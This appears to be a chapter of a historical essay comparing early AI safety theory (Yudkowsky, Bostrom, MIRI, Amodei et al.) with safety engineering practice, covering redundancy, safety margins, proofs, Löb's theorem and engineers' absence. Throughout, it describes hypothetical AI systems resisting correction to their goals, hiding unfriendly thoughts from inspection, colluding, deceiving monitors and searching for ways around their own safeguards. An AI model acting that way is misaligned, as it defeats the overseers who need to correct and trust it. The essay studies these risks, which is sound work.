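When engineers cannot fully trust one safeguard, they usually add another. In the example of the two cooling pumps, the second pump helps a lot if failures are independent, but much less if a flood can disable both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider redundancy when the threat is a person. The usual objection to redundancy in computer security is that an attacker who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a second copy of it.

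A machine that searches for a way around its safeguards is in the attacker's position. Suppose three safeguards each independently stop 99% of harmful plans, so that one harmful plan in a million gets past all three. This would be excellent protection if harmful plans arose at random, as bearing failures do. But a machine that considered five million harmful plans before acting would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that worked. If the safeguards shared a blind spot that let through one harmful plan in a thousand, the machine would have the same chance after considering about 5,000.

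The extra safeguards are still worth having, since 500 plans would have been enough to defeat a single safeguard. They make the search longer, which helps a lot against a machine of limited ability but much less against one that can search very widely. It also helps if the machine has to try its plans in the world, where people may notice failed attempts, instead of working them out in advance.

Littlewood and Strigini think security experts have been too quick to dismiss redundancy and probability. Even if attacks are deliberate, the system's owner doesn't know when the next one will succeed. In software experiments, separately written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs, but systems that combined them were still much more reliable on average than a single version. The best results should come from choosing each layer to be strong against whatever is most likely to get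 through the others.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this approach to current techniques for making AI systems do what people intend. They point out that ten techniques, like the pumps, protect no better than one if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques by whether each is vulnerable to seven conditions:

- The technique is too expensive for developers to adopt willingly.
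- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deceptive behaviour appears early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: having people grade the model's outputs, having another AI grade them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, which are all those on the list except cost and collusion. Using all three together might therefore add much less safety than one would expect from three techniques.

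Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining two other techniques, debate and representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose deception but could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It does not depend on rival AIs, but a model that had learned to deceive early on might fool it. The one weakness the two techniques share is that good behaviour might not carry over to new situations. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only one of the seven techniques without that weakness is a proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

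These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their text and summary table are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is open to deception and collusion. They also leave out monitoring after training and the organizations around the machine, where a safety engineer would look for more layers of protection. But the basic idea holds up well. A mediocre safeguard that fails under different conditions from the others can be worth more than a better one that fails when they all do.

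### Old problems and new ones

Safety engineers can fairly reply that much of this is familiar. People who write requirements for drones and delivery robots learn to assume that the machine will take every instruction in the narrowest and least convenient way, and they revise the requirements many times as they discover what they forgot to rule out. The reactor in England overheated because a computer followed a sensible-sounding instruction literally. Reliability engineers also knew well about unrepresentative tests and shared causes of failure before most of the theorists began to write about them. If the danger is that people specify the wrong thing and a machine does it, engineers had been dealing with it for decades.

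The reply is right about the original mistake but does not fully cover its possible consequences. The reactor's computer did not look for ways to keep following its original instruction after the engineers corrected it. A better rule would have solved the problem because the computer had no reason to get around it. The theorists worried about a machine that had such a reason and could interfere with its own safeguards.

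Engineers have faced this kind of opposition too, but mostly from people. One of Muehlhauser's readers mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company designed its cars to behave differently during official tests. Computer security experts routinely assume an intelligent attacker. Their experience makes the problem look less unprecedented than the theorists sometimes suggested. The theorists' case is still unusual because the opponent would be the product itself, pursuing the goal its designers gave it and perhaps more capable than they are.

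Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that developers can avoid this either by not building powerful autonomous maximizers or by finding a goal that gives the machine the right incentives towards people. System safety engineers would probably prefer the first option, since they generally try to eliminate a hazard before trying to control it. The economist Herbert Simon had suggested in 1956 that agents could accept any plan that was good enough, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that building a powerful maximizer might count as such a plan. Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly advocated finding the right goal, which designers would have to do before the machine is strong enough to resist changes to it.

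## Agent design as a safety method: proof, margins and no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not expect designers to get a second attempt at finding the right goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists this first among the features of a failure that kills everyone: "We don't get a second try." It adds that designers would first have to succeed at a great deal, because only an unprecedentedly competent machine could cause such a failure. Bridges and computer chips also have to work the first time anyone depends on them, and the theorists borrowed some methods from the engineers who make them.

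### A bridge for tanks

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, pointed out that "conservative" means opposite things to an investor and an engineer. An investor in a toll bridge conservatively assumes that only half the expected number of people will drive across, while the engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. People who forecast AI usually reason like the investor, and think it careful to predict slow progress and weak machines. Yudkowsky wanted designers to reason like the engineer, because a bridge designed for tanks can also carry minivans, but the reverse may not be true.

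He drew up tables of assumptions on this principle. Some of the entries are:

| | Easier for the designer | Conservative for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of self-improvement | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to reach superintelligence |
| Power over the world | The AI must cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own molecule-sized machinery and needs nobody |
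| Visibility | People can observe its thinking | It could probably hide unfriendly thoughts |
| Hardware and software | Reliable | Full of errors |
| The programmers | They fully understand the problem | They make fundamental philosophical mistakes |
| Stopping it | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must make no nonrecoverable errors |

The last requirement applies only to errors that nobody can undo, so it is less extreme than it sounds. Yudkowsky thought programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes. He wanted a goal system that could survive their mistakes, along with bits flipped by radiation and updates that had reached only part of the machine. He also admitted that one can always choose assumptions so conservative that no design will meet them.

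The bridge comparison makes Yudkowsky's safety margin look larger than it was. An engineer who expects minivans but builds for tanks has a lot of strength to spare. But Yudkowsky wrote that an extremely powerful AI, arriving very fast, was the most likely outcome as well as the conservative assumption. By his own forecast, then, much of the apparent margin was needed for the expected case.

Most of the safety in Yudkowsky's design comes from having the AI treat its goals as hypotheses about what it ought to want, so that a correction from its programmers counts as evidence. An AI that was certain of its goals would resist correction. If it had three goals and its programmers wanted to delete the third, it would refuse, because pursuing only two would be worse by its present standards. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it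 concludes that it should probably turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it knows that it has been wrong about goals before, and that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks first.

An AI that was uncertain about its goals would keep asking its programmers only as long as it thought they knew something about those goals that it didn't. Yudkowsky did not consider this uncertainty safe on its own and added several other mechanisms. Fourteen years later, Soares and his colleagues still had no satisfactory way to make an agent accept correction.

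Yudkowsky also worked through a series of named failures, such as a subgoal overriding the goal it should serve. This resembles engineers' failure modes and effects analysis, except that he mostly examined parts of the AI's mind.

### The flight recorder

In 2001, Yudkowsky was already worried about what Bostrom later called a treacherous turn. An inspection might find nothing wrong once an AI had hidden a change in its goals, so he proposed a flight recorder. If the hardware is completely deterministic and the recorder logs every input with its exact timing, people can rerun the AI's history, reconstruct its state at any instant, and search for the moment when it first thought of hiding something. To escape detection, the AI would have to fool both existing inspection tools and any that people might invent later. Yudkowsky wanted a record that neither the AI nor the staff could alter.

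The recorder would be very expensive, and Yudkowsky didn't expect the Singularity Institute to be able to afford one at the start. He thought it would relieve anxiety far more than it reduced risk. A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used since its creation, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. In a cheaper version, part of the AI would write readable summaries of its thoughts to a permanent log. This would work only if a wish to hide something appeared in the log before the AI could act on it, and if a person reading the log recognized it.

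An airliner's flight recorder survives a crash so that investigators can work out what happened and other airlines can avoid repeating it. Yudkowsky borrowed the device without the system of investigation that makes it so useful in aviation. His recorder was meant to catch one AI before it did any harm. Ideally, he wanted every organization to record every AI from its first moments. Those recordings could have given other projects near misses to learn from, but the reason he gave was that an earlier AI might pass something hidden to a later one.

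### A minus sign for regulation

Yudkowsky rated each policy he considered as a plus or a minus, and he rated regulation a minus. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, the people most likely to solve the problem. A committee would enforce whatever it found most plausible, probably some unbreakable version of Asimov's laws. A review board could help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and it would still impose its ideas on all the others.

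He also doubted that a court could check whether a project had complied. The Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their own blueprints, and an inspector can verify that fairly easily. But he thought that if a law required modular code, programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

Checking a design is difficult, but a regulator doesn't have to understand it better than its designers do. In Leveson's safety control structure, those at the upper levels ask for test results, audits and incident reports, and can act on them without knowing how to build the product. Yudkowsky considered regulators and gave reasons for leaving them out of his plan, though he did see some value in lists of design features, test problems and performance measures, provided that the pressure to use them stayed informal.

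Yudkowsky was more optimistic in 2001 than he later became. He expected even an all-out project to spend at least ten times as many working hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted in 2008, he recalled that even after he began to take Friendly AI into account, he had not emotionally believed that it could fail, and he compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt.

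### Building the wrong thing and building it wrongly

Yudkowsky (2006) returned to bridges in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published two years later in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His focus had shifted from heavy traffic to how engineers can know that a bridge will stand. No general method can predict whether an arbitrary computer program will even multiply two numbers, but engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one structure that will hold a 30-ton vehicle, not work out which of all possible structures would. With a safety margin, the engineer need not know exactly how much more the structure could hold.

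Yudkowsky contrasted this with alchemists, who hoped to get gold from lead but could not explain why their recipe should work. He thought some early researchers had expected intelligence from neural networks in much the same way. He feared that later researchers would succeed in making an intelligent program without understanding it, and would expect it to be friendly on equally weak grounds.

Yudkowsky took chip design as his model for a machine that rewrites itself. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its makers can't patch it once they have sold it, so they prove that the design is correct. At the time, a person chose the intermediate steps of the proof, a complicated program filled in the details, and a simple program checked every line. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as trustworthy as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might use similar methods to check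 changes to its own code, and so keep its goals through a long series of changes.

The number of changes explains why he wanted proof. Suppose an AI makes a billion changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63

To get the total risk down to about 1%, each change would have to be a hundred times safer still, and no realistic amount of testing could show that it was. Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing alone can't even confirm that a system meets the standard for airliners.

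A proof shows only that a design meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, people try to build the wrong thing, so even success would not benefit anyone. One of his examples was an AI programmed to bring about communism by people who sincerely believed communism would make everyone happy. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does. He thought the border between the two was thin, because people often need technical knowledge to work out what they want.

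Yudkowsky's example of technical failure came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and take that happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to truth. He said that even simple networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He also thought the scenario contradicted itself, since it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference.

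Hibbard was right about the networks, but there is no contradiction if the machine's knowledge and its goal are separate. The machine might know that the pictures were not people and still pursue whatever its fixed recognizer scored highly. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weaker against a design in which people keep correcting the recognizer, and Hibbard had proposed such a design by 2004. The argument lasted for years, and *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later contribution, calls the imagined machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker".

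Some of Leveson's accidents fit Yudkowsky's scheme. The Mars Polar Lander's crash was a technical failure, because its engineers wanted the right thing but their program did something they had not foreseen. The relief valve with the misleading lights fits less well, because the explosion depended on both the wiring and an operator who relied on the lights. The refrigeration unit and scrubber at Bhopal had presumably worked as designed until people let them go out of operation. Hazard analysts begin with a dangerous state of the whole plant and look for every route to it, including routes that appear years after the design is finished. Yudkowsky's two categories cover the designers' intentions and their understanding of the code, but have no obvious place for how people run the machine afterwards.

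### Where margins come from

Engineers express a safety margin as a ratio. Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, gives the example of a one-inch wire rope that can hold 103,400 pounds and carries a load of 20,000 pounds. Its factor of safety is:

103,400 / 20,000 = 5.17

Engineers can calculate a bridge's safety margin because strength and load have the same units. They can design it to carry ten times the expected traffic, but nobody knows how to measure whether an AI's goals would survive ten times the expected intelligence. Yudkowsky's margin was therefore a list of pessimistic assumptions, with no measure of how much protection they gave. USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a set of slides on bridges for computing researchers, ends its list of structural engineers' techniques with the question of what the equivalent of a safety margin would be in computing.

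The slides also describe how bridge builders came to use margins. A quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the nineteenth century failed. Engineers learned to study failures as well as successes, add redundant parts, and design for three to six times the calculated load. The bridge that Yudkowsky admired was therefore strong partly because earlier bridges had failed. He adopted the margin without the history of failures that had taught engineers how large to make it, because he did not expect to have such a history.

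Even a generous margin covers only the loads that someone has thought of. The designer of the Tay Bridge in Scotland made very little allowance for wind. The bridge opened in 1878 and fell in a gale the next year, with a train on it. Petroski (2004), in *Past and Future Failures*, blames most colossal failures on engineers' collective nearsightedness. In KUNC's *How safe is safe enough?* (2011), he said that "safe" is "a societal term", and that engineers need somebody to tell them what it means before they can design for it. *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety*, a book for structural, aeronautical and nuclear engineers, suggests that their field needs a "social science" as well as a physical one, whereas the theorists knew bridges mainly as applied physics.

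Safety margins were also less useful for the machine they imagined than for a bridge, because the machine might search for weaknesses in its own safeguards, whereas trucks don't search for a bridge's weakest girder. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that no system is secure if it looks for ways to defeat its own security, and that the one indispensable protection was an AI that does not want to hurt people. *AI safety mindset* therefore compares the problem with computer security and cryptography, where people have to think about how a safeguard could be turned against its purpose. Reliability engineers don't usually need to think that way about a pump. It illustrates this thinking with a story borrowed from a security expert, whose first thought about a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

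### Highly reliable agents

In 2014 MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, turned these ideas into a research programme. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divided the work into three parts: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, choosing good goals for it, and making sure that people can correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. They called the first part "highly reliable agent designs". It contained four problems:

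- Realistic world-models: how can an agent reason about a world that contains it? AIXI could not, because it was separate from its environment.
- Decision theory: which action is best when, for example, other people can predict the agent or run copies of it?
- Logical uncertainty: what probability should an agent give to a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove or disprove? One in ten seems sensible for the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, though the answer is already fixed.
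- Vingean reflection: how can an agent trust a successor cleverer than itself? It can't simply predict what the successor will do, because then the successor would not be cleverer.

Soares and Fallenstein used "reliable" in an unusual sense. Engineers estimate reliability from how often things fail, but Soares and Fallenstein had no failures to count. They wanted theoretical grounds for expecting an agent to pursue its goals in untested conditions and after it had redesigned itself. But they also made error tolerance a separate part of the agenda, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed *Corrigibility* as one of six supporting papers.

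MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the same agenda as published in a 2017 book, explains why theory came first. Little was known about how anyone would build such systems, so the researchers worked on concepts that future engineers were likely to need. They often began with an ideal agent that had unlimited computing power.

Computer chess shows why it can make sense to work out an ideal solution before a practical one. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. No computer could do that, so Shannon also described practical shortcuts. The perfect version made clear what the shortcuts were approximating. Someone who could not write a chess program even for an infinitely fast computer would not yet understand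 how to solve the problem.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

The best-known result of this approach was an obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, like a repeating pattern on a floor. For this to continue safely, each agent needs grounds for trusting the next.

Suppose that an agent will do something only after proving that it is safe. It uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. It now wants to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It might reason as follows about a successor in charge of a valve:

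1. The successor will open the valve only if it has found a proof in T that opening the valve is safe.
2. If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe.
3. So if the successor opens the valve, opening the valve is safe.

The difficulty is in step 2. The agent has to prove this step within T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when it can. This is true even though the step looks too obvious to need defending, since the agent relies on T for everything else.

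□P means "T can prove P". Löb's theorem is that if T can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then T can already prove P. The proof assumes that T can prove □P → P and uses a sentence S that refers to itself, which arithmetic makes possible. S is the sentence "If T can prove S, then P."

1. If T can prove S, it can prove □S → P, because that is what S states.
2. If T can prove S, it can also prove □S, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe.
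3. Putting these together, if T can prove S, it can prove P. In symbols, □S → □P.
4. By assumption, □P → P. So □S → P.
5. But □S → P is exactly what S states, and every step so far works inside T. So T has proved S.
6. T can therefore prove □S, and from step 4 it can then prove P.

If T could prove □P → P for every statement P, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system can prove in this way that whatever it proves is true. The agent can trust its successor's proof about the valve only if T already proves that opening the valve is safe. The agent would therefore have to approve each of the successor's actions in advance, even though the successor was meant to find safe actions that the agent could not find itself.

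One way round the obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger system: T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses plain T, but that successor must give its own successor something weaker still. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, each generation loses one and the tenth has none left, whereas a self-improving machine is supposed to become more capable with each generation. Alternatively, the agent could require only that every successor copy the same rule and the same system, without proving that the system is sound, but then no successor could adopt a better logic.

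The obstacle arises from requiring an agent to act only on proof, a very strict standard that mathematicians don't meet when they trust one another's theorems. It therefore does not show that self-improving machines are unsafe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, which can be confident in a successor without proving that it is always right. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for expected-utility maximizers, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows.

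### From ideal agents to trained networks

When MIRI announced its agenda on LessWrong, in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safe machine intelligence before having capable machines. They thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

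The success of neural networks strengthened the objection. Developers train a network by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well. Nothing in those values has to correspond to an axiom, a utility function or a rule about acting only on proof, so a theorem about agents with those features may not apply to the network. The researchers' best reply is the chess argument that if nobody can say what a trustworthy agent would do even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows what a practical system should approximate. But a shallow chess search is a cut-down version of a full one, and everyone already agreed on what counts as winning. It is much less clear that a trained network is a cut-down version of an ideal agent.

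The institute partly changed course, which suggests that it gave the objection some weight. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the research team would spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda. Taylor et al. (2016) set out the agenda's eight research areas and noted that the wider field was already interested in many of them. Several are closer to a safety margin than to a proof. In "mild optimization", for example, a system pursues its goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. "Conservative concepts" are learned categories that leave out unusual cases, so that a machine told to make a meal makes an ordinary one.

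### Verification, validity and accidents

Other researchers borrowed more openly from engineering. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied an open letter that thousands of people signed. They grouped the technical work under verification, validity, security and control. For a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, verification means checking that its software meets that requirement. Validity concerns whether the requirement is a good one. This one isn't, because the robot could keep emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the same dirt. Security is about keeping intruders out of the software, and control is about whether the owner can still correct the robot once it is running.

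Verification and validity roughly match two old engineering questions, whether a system was built correctly and whether it was the right system to build. Yudkowsky's distinction between technical and philosophical failure divides the subject in a similar way, though his vacuum cleaner would count as a technical failure if its designers had only wanted a clean floor. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also covered law, economics and professional ethics, so they treated an AI system's surroundings as part of the research, though not quite as part of the system.

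*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, adopted the word "accident". They used it for cases in which designers had a certain task in mind but the system they built and deployed produced harmful, unexpected results. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- It might cover its cameras so that it no longer sees any mess.
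- It might clean badly because people can't spare the time to check its work often enough.
- It might experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Leveson's definition of an accident is broader, since it doesn't depend on who or what contributed to the loss. Amodei and his colleagues sorted accidents by what had gone wrong with the robot's objective or its learning. Their paper hardly mentions the people who buy a robot, decide how many people will supervise it or ignore the first vase it breaks. It did bring back learning from failure, by proposing experiments in which a small system could misbehave harmlessly and researchers could try again. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) names the Amodei paper, the 2015 priorities and both of MIRI's agendas among the lists of problems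 it builds on, so within a few years machine learning researchers were drawing on all of them.

By 2016, the theorists and their allies had adopted proof and safety margins and were looking for ways to correct mistakes, but they had hardly used hazard analysis of the whole system. They treated operators mainly as programmers who could press a button or offer a correction. Incidents influenced the early work least, mainly because of Yudkowsky, whose writings show that he expected the first serious one to leave no chance to try again. The neglect of operators is harder to explain from what the theorists wrote, though it would follow naturally from imagining a machine that soon doesn't need them.

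### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares used engineering comparisons again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. A space probe illustrates the lack of a second attempt, since nobody can go and repair it after launch. A nuclear reactor illustrates a self-amplifying process that runs faster than people can react, with a narrow margin between normal operation and a runaway reaction. Computer security illustrates the difficulty of protecting a system against someone looking for the unusual case its designers forgot.

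Yudkowsky had already used the reactor in his 2006 chapter, to show that a tiny improvement in an AI might have enormous effects. The reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9994, one fission leads to an average of about 1/(1 − 0.9994), or some 1,700, before the chain dies out. If k is 1.0006, the reaction doubles roughly every 1,200 generations for as long as the conditions last. His account of the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, also shows careful engineering. Enrico Fermi had calculated the layer of the pile at which k would reach 1. On the day, he had a control rod withdrawn a little at a time and predicted where the readings would level off after each step. When an emergency rod dropped in automatically, he sent everyone to lunch. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of k, so they can't approach a threshold in this way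 with the same confidence.

The space probe comparison is accurate for a single probe but leaves out the rest of the programme. After losing the Mars Polar Lander, NASA investigated, corrected faults in a sister craft of similar design and landed it on Mars in 2008 as Phoenix. The engineers had another chance even though each probe had only one. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could prevent any later attempts. Whether they are right depends on whether weaker machines will fail first, and in ways that teach people something about stronger ones, which the comparison can't settle.

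The book does discuss institutions. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, one chapter uses Chernobyl and the *Titanic* to argue that when authorities treat a disaster as unthinkable, people "have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun". The chapter also lists financial incentives and the optimism of young sciences as causes. A system safety engineer would recognize these causes, but would normally respond by changing who reports to whom, who can stop the work and what evidence they need. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

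## Why aviation, nuclear and medical safety engineers were largely absent

The theorists took many of their comparisons from bridges, chips and reactors, but few of the engineers who keep such things safe joined their discussions. Throughout the period, people also tried to make the AI systems of the time safe, and some of them knew the engineering literature. These systems managed files, advised doctors and, for a few days in 1999, controlled a spacecraft.

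It is harder to establish why so few of them went on to consider superintelligence. People seldom publish their reasons for staying out of a discussion, so some of the explanations are documented and others are inferred.

### Safety work on existing AI

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni, AI researchers at the University of Washington, asked how to stop a program from doing harm while it carries out an order. They took the title from Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, someone tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring a disk below 90% full, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

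Weld and Etzioni considered giving the program a utility function, but it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They preferred a program that accepts any plan that achieves its goal and respects its constraints. The stronger kind of constraint, "dont-disturb", names a condition that the program must not make false. For the disk, the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. When an action might break the condition, the program has four options:

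- Disavow: go ahead, if the action would only bring about something that was already the case at the start.
- Confront: if the harm occurs only in certain circumstances, make sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- Evade: keep the condition true in some other way, such as by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse: drop the action and look for another.

If the action deletes a paper that is not on tape, only the last two are available. If the program can find no safe plan, it does not carry out the order. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the program to tidy up afterwards, for example by recompressing files it had to open. A direct order overrides this constraint.

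In Leveson's terms, dont-disturb is a safety constraint. Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how agent safety relates to software safety, and cited Leveson's 1986 article on the subject. Their method assumes that the program has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes its world. It also requires someone to think of each condition in advance.

Medical computing came closer to system safety. In *Safe expert systems* (1990), Fox noted growing concern about programs that helped people make decisions in medicine and industrial process control. John Fox worked at a cancer research institute, and in 2000 he and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book on AI in hazardous applications. In a notice about the book, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), Fox explained that their programs were safety-critical because they were meant for the care of real patients.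 He and Das wanted design tools with a strong enough mathematical basis to offer some guarantee of quality, so they developed PROforma, a language for specifying how a program should make decisions and manage a course of care. It uses what Fox calls a logic of argumentation, in which a program weighs the reasons for and against each option. The book also covered hazard management, and Fox told other AI researchers that safety was a critical research issue for their field.

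NASA applied established methods to a more independent machine. In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1. It planned and carried out the probe's activities and diagnosed faults. Its parts ran at the same time, which made it vulnerable to a timing error. One part checks whether anything has changed and, if nothing has, stops to wait for a signal. If the change comes between the check and the wait, the signal arrives too early and that part waits forever.

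Two years before the flight, NASA researchers had found errors of this kind in one section of the program. They used a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which a program's steps can occur. During the flight, a similar error in a section they had not checked stopped Remote Agent. Ground staff worked out the cause, and NASA completed the experiment a few days later. The engineers knew what the program was supposed to do, could see that it had stopped, and could try again.

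Other engineers treated AI as a tool for their own work. In *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering*, Zerkani and Baker (1994) considered how AI could help people analyse the safety of ordinary systems, starting from those systems' requirements.

It is hard to say how much work of this sort there was. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed up citations, and ended with 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. The most common concern in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that includes work on corrigibility. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research naturally extends older safety practice.

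Their review is good evidence that most published work on AI safety had little to do with superintelligence, but weaker evidence about engineers' involvement, because it did not count the authors' professions. It also left out papers whose results applied only to one field, the kind that people working on aircraft or medical devices would be most likely to publish. The number of papers grew mainly from 2016, when the early period was ending.

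Whether these engineers were absent depends partly on how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats many technical fields within today's AI safety as examples of safety engineering, but points out that defining the whole subject that way would exclude other projects. Specialists in aviation, nuclear and medical safety had little part in the discussion of superintelligence in particular, although some of them and their colleagues in AI were working on related problems at the time.

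### No machine and no failure record

The most obvious explanation is that these engineers had no data to analyse. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that nobody could use actuarial statistics to assign a small annual probability to an AI catastrophe, as one can for an asteroid strike, and he thought this made the risk more worrying. His remark shows that the theorists knew the data were missing. Given how safety engineers work, it is reasonable to infer that the lack of data kept them away.

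Engineers can estimate the probability of a disaster without a record of previous ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The study's analysts didn't need a history of reactor catastrophes because they knew something about pumps, valves and operators. Nobody knew what the components of a superintelligence would be, so its risks could not be estimated in the same way.

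People also have to create a failure record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with new medicines. A regulator may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but it knows what liver damage is and how to test for it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the terms, tests and reporting systems for counting such harms. AI had little of this in the early period. A timeline of AI failures by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), appeared only at the end of that period.

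This explanation accounts well for the absence of people who calculate failure probabilities, but less well for the absence of system safety engineers, who start from hazards and often work on a design before anyone has built it. They could at least have asked who would control such a machine, what feedback those people would get, and who could order them to stop.

### Nobody asked for the work

Most safety engineers work on what an employer, customer or regulator needs. The US Air Force had asked for system safety after its missile explosions, but no superintelligence had injured anyone, no company wanted one certified, and no regulator required an assessment. It is again an inference that this lack of demand kept engineers away, but it fits what risk professionals do when someone asks for their help.

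For example, a US programme for terrorism insurance gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and releases 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. A light wind from the southwest carries it about ten kilometres. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened, but the law required them to evaluate such attacks. Carpenter and colleagues would like specialists to write similarly detailed scenarios about AI and pass them to separate teams of underwriters, who would estimate the probability and cost of each scenario.

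Professionals can therefore analyse an event with no failure record if someone with authority wants an answer. The comparison is imperfect because the effects of explosives and caesium are well known, whereas people disagreed about what a superintelligence could do.

The timing of the industry's later interest supports the same explanation. In August 2018, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, called the safe use of AI a top priority because self-learning systems were becoming responsible for decisions that affect people, property and the environment (DNV, 2018). By then, AI had reached the industries whose safety DNV assesses.

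The explanation is weaker for academics, who choose more of their own topics. Leveson and her colleagues at other universities did not need a customer's permission to write about superintelligence. But they depended on grants and on journals that expected evidence from accidents or working systems, and neither existed for superintelligence.

### Rules that kept AI out

Safety-critical industries also had rules that discouraged using AI. The best-known example is IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, whose first parts appeared in 1998. It sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million.

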